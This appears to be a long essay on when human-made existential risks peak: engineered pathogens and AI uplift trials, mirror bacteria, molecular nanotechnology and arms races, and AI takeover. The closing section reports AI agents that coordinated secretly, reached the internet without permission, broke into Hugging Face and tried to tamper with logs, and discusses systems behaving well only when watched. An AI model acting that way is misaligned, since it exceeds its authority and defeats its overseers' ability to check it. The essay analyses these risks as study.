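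Human-made dangers could considerably shorten the time civilisation is likely to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 1% a year and that one such war in a hundred would permanently end civilisation. The chance of nuclear war ending civilisation would then be 1 in 10,000 a year, reaching a cumulative 50% after about 6,900 years. If one war in ten were permanent, it would reach 50% after about 690 years. Staying short of the threshold is therefore most dangerous if nuclear war is both likely and hard to recover from, but there is less evidence for the second condition.

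The claim also depends on the risk staying high, but people can reduce some risks without becoming posthuman. An asteroid at least 1 km across strikes about once in 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance in an average century. Astronomers have now traced the paths of about 95% of asteroids that size, and Ord's estimate for the coming century, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, is 1 in 120,000. Tracking lowered the estimate by showing that most of the known asteroids are not on course to hit the Earth, whereas deflection, disarmament and food reserves could lower other risks by changing the world itself.

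If such efforts kept improving, the total risk could stay small forever. A risk that began at 1% a century and halved every century would add up to about 2% over all future time. Such a decline isn't guaranteed, and unenhanced people might fail to sustain it. Even if they succeeded, the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, and humanity would die out if it could neither adapt nor leave.

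## When is synthetic biology most dangerous?

The long survival of *Homo sapiens* is no evidence about the risk from engineered pathogens, because nobody could make one for nearly all of that time. Synthetic biology is the clearest case of a technology that could cause a catastrophe without any posthuman capability. Virologists can already construct a virus from its genetic sequence, whereas nobody has built a molecular assembler or a superintelligence. But posthuman capabilities might protect people from disease better than from any other threat, since a mind running on a computer cannot be infected by a pathogen. The danger could therefore rise until the transition to posthumanity and fall after it, although how far it falls depends on who and what still has a living body.

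### A danger that already exists

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which states make in large plants and can guard. The main obstacle to biological weapons has been skill. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) takes this point from a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the difficulty of the research has held back bioweapons more than access to materials has. The materials keep getting cheaper. Kits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses sell online for a few hundred dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and the work fits in a small laboratory. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker would not have to manufacture it in bulk.

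Bostrom drew an early warning from an accident in which Australian researchers, who wanted to control mice, were trying to turn mousepox into a contraceptive virus. Their version killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature. Bostrom concluded that dangerous information would be hard to contain in open research programmes, and that better vaccines would not guarantee that defence kept pace with offence. But the virus doesn't affect people, and the result concerns only how deadly an infection is. How far a virus spreads before it kills matters just as much in an epidemic.

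As synthetic biology gets easier, more people will be able to do it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, imagined *N* people who each have a probability *P* of bringing down civilisation in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting ln(0.5) ÷ (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)) years. If *P* is one in a million, that is 231 years with 3,000 such people and 23 years with 30,000.

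The formula is sound, but nobody knows *P*. Sotos thought one in a million was probably too low, but *P* has to cover wanting to end civilisation, trying to and succeeding. If each of 3,000 capable people had a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, civilisation's median lifespan would be 231,000 years. The average *P* would probably also fall as access widened, because newcomers would be less skilled than specialists.

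Few people would want to cause human extinction. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, pointed out that anyone who deliberately kills all of humanity must be willing to die and want everyone else dead. That excludes most governments and political terrorists, who want their own side to survive. It leaves people such as lone attackers with private grudges, who have usually had the least means to do it. Torres thought that far more people might cause a catastrophe by accident than on purpose. For example, the people running a state weapons programme have no reason to seek extinction but could lose control of what they make.

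### From a pandemic to extinction

The "doomsday virus" that Bostrom feared would combine high virulence and mortality with long latency, so carriers could spread it around the world before anyone noticed. But killing everyone is much harder than causing a pandemic. A virus that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million survivors. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach people on islands and in remote settlements, who would have heard the news and might have cut themselves off.

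Defenders can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each case would infect *R* other people without precautions, the outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections, which is two-thirds if *R* is 3 and nine-tenths if *R* is 10. Isolation, masks and clean air help, even against a pathogen nobody has identified. But an engineered pathogen might have a very high *R*, and the people who run farms and power stations cannot all stay at home. A severe pandemic could therefore cause a collapse without killing everyone, and whether survivors would recover is as uncertain as it is after a nuclear war.

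Forecasters disagree most about whether a pandemic would lead to extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 170 people, half of them specialists and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2100. The median specialist's estimate was 10.25%, less than three times the median superforecaster's 4%. But when Clancy estimated the annual risks implied by the participants' answers, the specialists' figure for extinction was 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, although no one has a track record of predicting extinctions.

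### What AI has added so far

If skill is the main barrier, an AI model that can coach a beginner might remove it. The most direct test is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the construction of a virus, using a harmless one. They worked without instruction or protocols. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

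The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The top of that range makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users. The trial supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified pieces, so neither completion rate is the chance that a novice could make a dangerous virus.

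AI helps much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. On one test, on fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Novices apparently get much less help from the models than the models can give.

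Poor advice also held the novices back in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the transcripts of the trial and found that the models were frequently wrong, whereas models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current systems, since better models can correct bad advice even if they do little for poor manual skill. The analysis assessed only the advice, so only another trial could show how much more novices would now achieve.

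The remaining barrier, hands-on laboratory skill, may be weaker than it sounds. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Machines may also supply some of those skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. People still built and stocked the laboratory and fixed some of its failures, and it handled only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals.

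Designing something new is a separate problem from following a known recipe. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to compose complete viral genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Specialists made these viruses, which do not attack people, and composing a small working genome is far from choosing how a human disease spreads and kills. But AI models like these can be fairly small, so rules aimed at the largest computing projects would miss them.

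OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. These were precautions, so they are weaker evidence of danger than they may appear. The safeguards do little to reduce the risk from models that anyone can download and alter.

Defenders have begun to use the same tools. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to develop vaccines faster. The United States has introduced new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, and one start-up says its model can recognise AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Checks on orders will help most while people still have to buy DNA from a company, and would become much weaker if cheap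 machines let everyone make their own.

### Mirror life

An engineered virus would still be made of the molecules that immune systems evolved to deal with, but a mirror organism would be made of their mirror images. Many biological molecules are chiral, which means they differ from their mirror image, as a hand does. Known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Evolution could not make this change because it proceeds in small steps, but a laboratory might. Chemists can already make large, working mirror proteins, and other scientists are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts.

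Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The *Microbial Primer* on mirror bacteria explains that virtually all the molecules that trigger the first line of defence are chiral, so their mirror versions would probably not fit the body's receptors. Some antimicrobial defences work regardless of handedness, but it is unclear what would activate them if the receptors did not respond. Slower defences, such as antibodies, could in principle bind to mirror molecules, but a full response requires the body to cut up an invader's proteins and display the fragments, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut.

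*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) examines how mirror bacteria might infect hosts and survive in the environment. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in its tissues even if they were not adapted to that host. The same might happen in other animals and in plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many predators might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using many of the nutrients that ordinary life makes, but common bacteria can also live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, so mirror versions of those bacteria might too.

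The 38 scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most had started out sceptical, and some had hoped to make such bacteria themselves. They judged that the capability was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create these organisms, even with built-in safeguards, because someone could remove the safeguards. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Micah Hanks, writing in The Debrief, quotes its warning that the loss of vulnerable species could disrupt whole ecosystems. According to the report, releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria might reduce their numbers but had little realistic prospect of preventing the harm.

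Bacteria that spread through soil and water would be harder to stop than an epidemic that spreads from person to person. Preventing nine-tenths of human transmission would not end the outbreak, because people would still be exposed to the bacteria in the environment. The harm would also be permanent if nobody could remove them. Adamala and colleagues did not predict human extinction, and they said countermeasures might protect some places. But if only a few protected populations survived on a ruined planet, that might well count as a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

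*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) recalls that two early enthusiasts, George Church and Ed Regis, expected in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms would be safely contained because they would not interact with the rest of life. That same lack of interaction could also make them dangerous, because organisms that cannot infect or digest a mirror cell cannot keep its numbers down. Church later signed the warning about mirror life.

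Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, agree that the risks far outweigh the benefits, but they doubt that immune systems would be completely defenceless. The anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of mirror-form amino acids, and a vaccine based on that material produced antibodies and helped immune cells engulf the target. This kind of response does not depend on cutting up proteins, though they would not want to rely on it for survival. They also point out that mirror microbes might already exist unnoticed, since by one estimate scientists cannot grow 99% of microbes in the laboratory. If so, the living world is already coping with mirror microbes, but they have no evidence that this is the case.

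The Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences from mirror life. It adds that British government advisers raised the doubt that reversed molecules might also make it harder for mirror bacteria to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues have a partial answer, since bacteria that grow between cells and meet no resistance may not need to enter them.

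Opinion varied more at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the workshop's proceedings, reports that participants asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature at all, whether predators would eat them and how quickly an immune system would respond. One participant thought natural barriers might stop anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) describes meetings in Japan where speakers emphasised possible new drugs and materials.

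The argument that mirror life could cause a catastrophe is better supported for individual mechanisms than for the whole organism, which nobody has observed. Scientists can test much of the argument with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. The case for a ban doesn't require a high probability of disaster, because chemists have other ways to make the useful molecules. A ban will be hardest to enforce once the work becomes easy. Some of its supporters wrote in Think Global Health that they could hardly imagine how anyone would stop a sufficiently motivated attacker at that point. Mirror life is therefore a transition risk that becomes a permanent state risk once someone makes it. If AGI comes within a decade or so and speeds up research, the ability to make mirror life could arrive during the transition to posthumanity.

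### At the threshold and after it

Bostrom thought nanomedicine might eventually end worries about biological weapons. Sensors could also detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in air and sewage, buildings could sterilise their air, people could redesign their bodies, and some might give up biological bodies altogether. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued more generally that risk falls after the transition. This is plausible for disease in particular, because several of these defences would work against a pathogen nobody had seen before.

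However, the defences would probably arrive later than the weapons. A pathogen's design is only information, and after the first sample the pathogen copies itself, but people have to manufacture filters, sensors and vaccines and deliver them to billions. Sotos pointed out that even a superintelligence would have to wait if its plan for killing everyone required seven billion doses of something. A friendly one would face the same delay in vaccinating everyone. The most dangerous period is therefore likely to be the last years before the threshold and the first years within it, when design tools are excellent and most people still breathe unfiltered air.

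The specialists in the forecasting tournament seem to expect something like this. If the risk is constant within each period, their median answers, as Clancy reports them, imply the following annual chances of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity:

| Pathogen | Forecasters | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Specialists | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.05% |
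| Not engineered | Specialists | 0.21% | 0.07% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens falls by a factor of seven after 2050, to the superforecasters' level. Their estimate for other pathogens also falls, by a factor of three, so part of the drop may reflect an expectation of generally better medicine. The superforecasters' estimates for both change little. The comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, which were about dates rather than posthuman capability.

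Protection after the transition would be uneven. An uploaded mind would be immune to every germ, but it would depend on people who could still be infected until machines could run power stations and replace their own parts. If most people adopted the same redesigned body, a pathogen that could overcome its defences would threaten all of them. People who stayed unmodified, because of poverty or conviction, would have to rely on pathogen sensors and clean air. The tools for designing pathogens would keep improving, so defences that worked at the time of the transition might fail a century later.

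Protecting the living world would be even harder. Adamala and colleagues doubted that anyone could deploy countermeasures against mirror bacteria on a large enough scale. A technologically mature civilisation might be able to remove them from all soils and oceans. A civilisation that was posthuman only because its people lived for 600 years might be no better at this than we are. It would still need crops, and its people would have more years in which they could be exposed to the bacteria.

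A larger posthuman population could also raise the risk. If each of the trillion people on Bostrom's checklist could bring down civilisation, each person's annual chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 330 trillion for civilisation to last even the 231 years in Sotos's first example. Good character could hardly make the chance that low. The civilisation would have to make such attacks almost impossible, by restricting the tools or by leaving a pathogen very little to infect.

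How much danger remains after the threshold depends partly on whose survival counts. Under Bostrom's definition, disease could no longer cause extinction once uploads or other machine minds could maintain themselves, even if it killed every biological human. For anyone who cares about the human species itself, engineered disease would remain an extinction risk.

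## When is advanced nanotechnology most dangerous?

Advanced nanotechnology poses almost no direct danger today because nobody has built the machines it would need. People would have to design them from scratch, whereas synthetic biologists work with organisms and viruses that evolved to multiply. The danger would begin when the machines became possible, and its size would then depend largely on who had them first and how soon anyone could defend against them.

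### From nanomaterials to nanofactories

The nanotechnology on sale today is mostly fine particles, coatings and very small electronic parts. The main worry is that the particles might harm health or the environment. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, found a broad consensus forming only on this issue. The particles cannot multiply, so they are a pollution problem rather than an existential risk.

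Molecular manufacturing is a different idea, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, so that each reaction added a few atoms exactly where a design required them. He first proposed an assembler, a microscopic robot that could build almost anything, including another assembler. He later described the nanofactory, a desktop machine whose smallest devices would join molecules into parts, which conveyors would carry to larger devices for assembly. A moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a kilogram of this machinery could produce far more in an hour than a kilogram of ordinary machinery, and its products could include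 more nanofactories.

Drexler called this "nanotechnology". Open Philanthropy (2015) notes in a document on his views that the word now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science, and that the newer name for his idea is atomically precise manufacturing.

### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters in which he and Drexler argued about it. Smalley's original objection was that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said an assembler would position whole molecules, whose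 bonds would hold their atoms in place, as they do when an enzyme positions molecules.

Smalley then argued that the comparison with enzymes counted against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, and living things that rely on them cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. Assemblers that used enzymes would have the same limits, and assemblers that worked in a vacuum would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler replied that holding the molecules in position would do much of what an enzyme does, because it would line them up correctly and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

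Drexler had the better argument in the first exchange, since Smalley was attacking a design that nobody had proposed. The later objection is much stronger, and only experiments can settle it. Drexler had calculations and computer models but no working device. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US nanotechnology programme, came to a similar view. According to the Foresight Institute's *National academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the review found that the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict and that there seemed to be no experiments to support a prediction, and it recommended doing some. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, was fairly pleased with this result.

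Since then, the clearest progress has been in protein design, one of Drexler's suggested starting points. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and in 2025 his laboratory reported computer-designed enzymes whose overall shapes differ from those of natural enzymes that do the same job. But these proteins still work in water, so Smalley's objection still applies. Physicists can also move single atoms on a surface with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, which shows that precise positioning is possible, though extremely slow. Neither line of work has produced a general assembler. Molecular manufacturing therefore remains a serious proposal that nobody has demonstrated, and every danger described below depends on somebody making it work.

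### Runaway replicators

The best-known fear is "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and turn the living world into more of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000), who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how fast this "ecophagy" (eating the environment) could happen. He estimated that the simplest machine able to do it would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself.

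All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. About 23% of that is carbon, which the machines would mostly consist of, so they could reach a total mass of roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. One machine would have to double about 109 times to reach that mass, producing about 6.5 × 10³² machines. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three hours. Freitas gets about two hours, using a formula in which unfinished copies already help with the work. For most of this time there would be almost nothing to see, because 17 minutes (ten doublings) before the end, the machines would have reached only a thousandth of their final mass.

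Real growth would be much slower. Some bacteria double every 15 minutes, and at that rate one bacterium's descendants would outweigh the rest of life in little more than a day. They run out of food or suitable conditions long before then. Replicators would face shortages too. Sulphur is so scarce in living things and rock that some of Drexler's designs would take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves if they had to collect it. Rock also contains too little energy to be worth consuming. If the wind spread the replicators from a single starting point, they would take about a month to cover the Earth.

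Waste heat sets the strictest limit on how fast replicators could consume living matter. Freitas assumed that building the machines would release 100 megajoules per kilogram, so converting all 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter would release 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth that was 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ more watts into space and would shed this heat in 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, but even if they heated its whole surface to the boiling point of water, they would need days rather than hours. Drexler thought that far more efficient chemistry might be possible in theory, which would remove most of the limit, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

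The 20-month estimate may be too long. The 100 megajoules are supposed to be the energy needed to build a kilogram of finished machine, and only 23% of the living matter would become machines. Counting only that part shortens the time to between four and five months. This would still leave time to notice the attack, especially if satellites were looking for unexplained hot spots, as Freitas recommended. Replicators slow enough to avoid detection by their heat would take many years, and would have to consume at least 0.4%, and perhaps as much as 10%, of living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

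The heat limit does not protect against some other designs. Freitas considered airborne replicators built almost entirely from the elements in air and powered by sunlight. They would be very difficult to make, but in theory they could block out the Sun within two days of the first one's release. Sunlight would go from 1% dimmer to completely blocked in only three and a half hours, though sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. As a defence, Freitas proposed dropping 88 kg of tiny robots at each of a million sites, where they would spread fine nets and clear the air in about a day. This might work, but people would have to make the robots in advance, using molecular manufacturing.

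Freitas thought an accident of this kind was highly unlikely, because designing a machine that can eat every sort of living thing would take long, deliberate effort. Bostrom agreed that engineers could prevent accidents. They could avoid building machines that copy themselves, keep the machines in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical not found in nature, or ensure that almost any copying error would stop them from working. He was less sure that armies would accept such restrictions, since countries had used nuclear technology for weapons as well as reactors.

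### Deliberate release

Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs, five places above accidental misuse. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it. He also thought its production would be hard to control, because it would not require rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories. He offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion, and it is based on these comparisons, not on an estimate of how likely the technology is.

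Replicators would be more dangerous if someone used them as a weapon. An attacker could release them in many places, and Freitas calculated that using 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut the time they took to spread from a month to six hours. The machines could multiply quietly, stop, and then all begin to destroy living things at once. They would not need to convert the world into copies of themselves, so the heat limit would be much less reassuring. An attacker might also choose an easier target than all life. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that ate one uniform, energy-rich material, such as road asphalt, tyre rubber or the insulation on electrical wiring. These would not kill anyone directly, but they could bring down an industrial society.

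As with engineered pathogens, very few people would want to kill everyone, and most of them would lack the skill. But while a pathogen designer can begin with a natural virus, someone designing a replicator that eats everything would have no natural version to start from.

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful production would not provide a starting point either. A nanofactory would be fixed in place, take in purified chemicals and follow instructions from a computer. It could make another nanofactory, but none of its parts could survive outside it or find raw materials, so it could not escape and consume a forest. Drexler had already told Smalley that such factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

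If the argument is right, most of the danger of an accident goes away, since nobody would need to build a machine that could replicate out of control. Deliberate release would still be a danger, though a smaller one. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could build free-living replicators with great difficulty, and they wanted a ban on them. Bostrom's ranking therefore looks less convincing, because his attacker would have to create the weapon rather than steal or misuse an ordinary tool. But the danger of an arms race would remain, because a safe, fixed factory that can copy itself and make almost anything is what countries would need for one. Phoenix and Drexler thought military competition was the greater problem.

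### Arms races

Gubrud (1997) argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that molecular manufacturing would make peace between well-matched rivals unstable in two ways. The first is by speeding up the build-up of weapons. If factories can copy themselves every 15 minutes, a country that starts an hour after its rival is four doublings behind and has a sixteenth as much production capacity, and one that starts three hours after has about 1/4,000. A country that fell a year behind during the Cold War could catch up, but here a short delay might be decisive, so each side would want to start first, or as soon as it suspected the other had started.

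The second concerns the decision to attack. Gubrud imagined rival forces made up of huge numbers of small weapons, mixed together in the oceans and in orbit. As the numbers grew, each weapon would be closer to its nearest enemy, so a surprise attack everywhere at once would take less time. No warning could travel faster than light, so the victim might lose much of its force before it could respond. Submarines would no longer be safe, because cheap sensors would fill the sea. Even if both sides preferred peace, each might fear that waiting to attack would mean losing.

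Gubrud thought deep shelters, swarms of interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs might eventually make a nuclear arsenal useless, removing the main reason great powers avoid war. But the factories producing these systems could also make nuclear weapons by the million, and he was unsure whether fear of those weapons would keep commanders calm.

His picture of a full build-up within a day is probably too fast for early systems, as he partly recognised. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, making a million tonnes of weapons in a day would take an average of 1.2 × 10¹² watts, more than a tenth of all the power people were generating in 2000. Limited energy would therefore stop the doubling fairly soon and make a short delay less disastrous, although building a million tonnes of small guided weapons in one day would still be unprecedented.

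The Cold War also suggests that countries do not always build as many weapons as they can. Gubrud himself estimated that the superpowers could have made several times as many nuclear weapons at a tolerable cost, but had no reason to. He doubted that such restraint would last if weapons were almost free. His stronger reason for doubt is that extra nuclear warheads add little once each side can destroy the other, whereas in a conventional war a country with a few times as many weapons may win.

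Kosal notes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the new class of weapons forecast by enthusiasts "remains to be realized". This is evidence against exaggerated claims for today's nanotechnology, but weaker evidence about what would follow if nanofactories worked, because no army has had one.

Trade might also restrain countries less than it does now. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues that a country able to make everything for itself would have less reason to stay on good terms with others. Gubrud added that the same change could put people out of work and start disputes over the seabed and space just as the new weapons appeared. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix list global war and worldwide oppressive government among the dangers. A war that most people survived could still end in lock-in under a single victor.

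### The window of vulnerability

Bostrom expected a period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicator and an effective defence, which Drexler called an "active shield". The shield would work like an immune system for the planet, using machines that find and disable hostile ones. Because an attacker would need only one design that got through, the shield would have to work everywhere, even against designs its makers had not seen.

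Freitas was more optimistic. Disabling a machine generally takes less energy and sophistication than building one, and defenders can concentrate on attacking while the replicators also have to feed and multiply. But these advantages matter mainly before the replicators begin to destroy. He thought only preparation would remain fully effective after that, and defenders can prepare only once they have the technology themselves. Anyone who can build the defence can probably also build the weapon, so there will almost certainly be a period when the weapon is possible and the defence isn't ready.

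While the window is open, the danger accumulates like any state risk. At 1% a year, it would reach about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. Freitas and Ralph Merkle used this reasoning in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) to argue that attempts to block research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might build defences, leaving the world less safe. Their conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise that blocking research would fail is doubtful while the work needs large, expensive teams, as Gubrud thought it would, because governments can find and regulate such projects. It becomes more plausible once small groups can do the same work.

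The shield could also be dangerous. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that it might malfunction and attack the living world, much as an immune system can attack the body. A country might also see a rival's worldwide swarm of defensive machines as preparation for war, and would find it hard to verify that the machines were only for defense.

The risk from advanced nanotechnology is close to zero before the technology works, and is probably highest when several countries have just acquired it and nobody has tested defences or agreed rules. Gubrud likewise expected the danger of war to be greatest when the technology emerges. Its emergence could also mark the start of posthumanity, since machines able to repair the body molecule by molecule might extend life far beyond 500 years. A superintelligence might design defences quickly, which is one reason some people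 would prefer superintelligence to come first.

### Once the defences work

A mature defence could make free-living replicators a minor problem. Freitas estimated that 10²¹ monitoring robots could inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1% of the power people generated at the time. But the monitoring would have to continue for as long as anyone could design replicators, and a system able to inspect every living cell could easily watch people as well.

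Changing bodies would protect people less against nanotechnology than against disease. An uploaded mind still runs on a physical computer, and a replicator that eats wire insulation could disable that computer, or a missile could destroy it. A shield against replicators would not prevent war between the countries that operate it. Cheap factories would still make weapons, and each new generation of weapons might bring back the pressure to strike first.

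Gubrud thought very distant settlements in space might eventually reduce this pressure, because no surprise attack could reach them all at once. Until then, he saw no lasting safety without a single international security system. He hoped that countries would create one by agreement and keep their own local laws. They could begin with mutual inspections, since factories mass-producing weapons would be hard to hide. He wanted them to start while they were at peace, because once an arms race had begun, each side would fear losing the lead if it let inspectors in.

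## When are artificial general intelligence and enhanced or uploaded minds most dangerous?

Building a mind far beyond the human range would itself be the transition to posthumanity, or at least the start of it, whereas engineered pathogens and nanofactories could exist while everyone was still an ordinary human. The main dangers of superhuman minds are therefore transition risks. People might lose control of the first ones, or a few people might use them to take control of everyone else. A world that got through this period safely might never face the same danger again.

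AI companies build a new and more capable generation of systems every few months, and each generation carries its own risk. The idea that a transition risk comes only once therefore fits a single launch better than current practice. If each of ten generations had a 2% chance of permanently escaping human control, the total chance would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), whether the ten took ten months or ten years. The danger grows with the number of generations, although a faster pace leaves people less time to learn from each one.

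### The case for AI takeover

The usual argument is that developers build a system whose goals differ from those they intended, the system has reasons to resist correction and is capable enough to succeed, and humanity doesn't get a second attempt.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains the two ideas behind the first half of the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. A brilliant machine could therefore care only about solving a mathematical problem, like the machine in Bostrom's example that consumes the solar system to do so. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with almost any task, so an AI might pursue both without hostility towards people.

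The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train their systems on human writing, reward the behaviour they want and test the results. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control like earlier technologies. It has a good answer to Bostrom's example. Companies would hand important decisions to an AI only after it had proved reliable in less important ones, and a system that took its instructions so literally would fail long before then.

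Their answer works less well for a system that understands what its developers want and behaves well only when they are checking. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems to oversee others reliably. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. These findings are good evidence that training can go wrong unnoticed, but do not show that the resulting goals would be catastrophic.

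Resistance to correction also depends on the kind of system. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that instrumental convergence does not imply that every capable AI must seek power. An AI that does a small job and then stops would gain little from surviving. The pressure to seek power should be strongest in systems that work on long projects with little supervision, which are the systems companies want for automating research.

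An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence for the prediction that a system will break rules and conceal its actions when this helps with an ordinary task. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the tests were scored, so the incident is not evidence of a long-term plan to gain power.

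An AI that resisted people would still have to defeat them, and many sceptics doubt that it could. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage and that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. He expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which also depends on what people let a system control. Even a superintelligence might have to wait for experiments and supplies of specialised materials.

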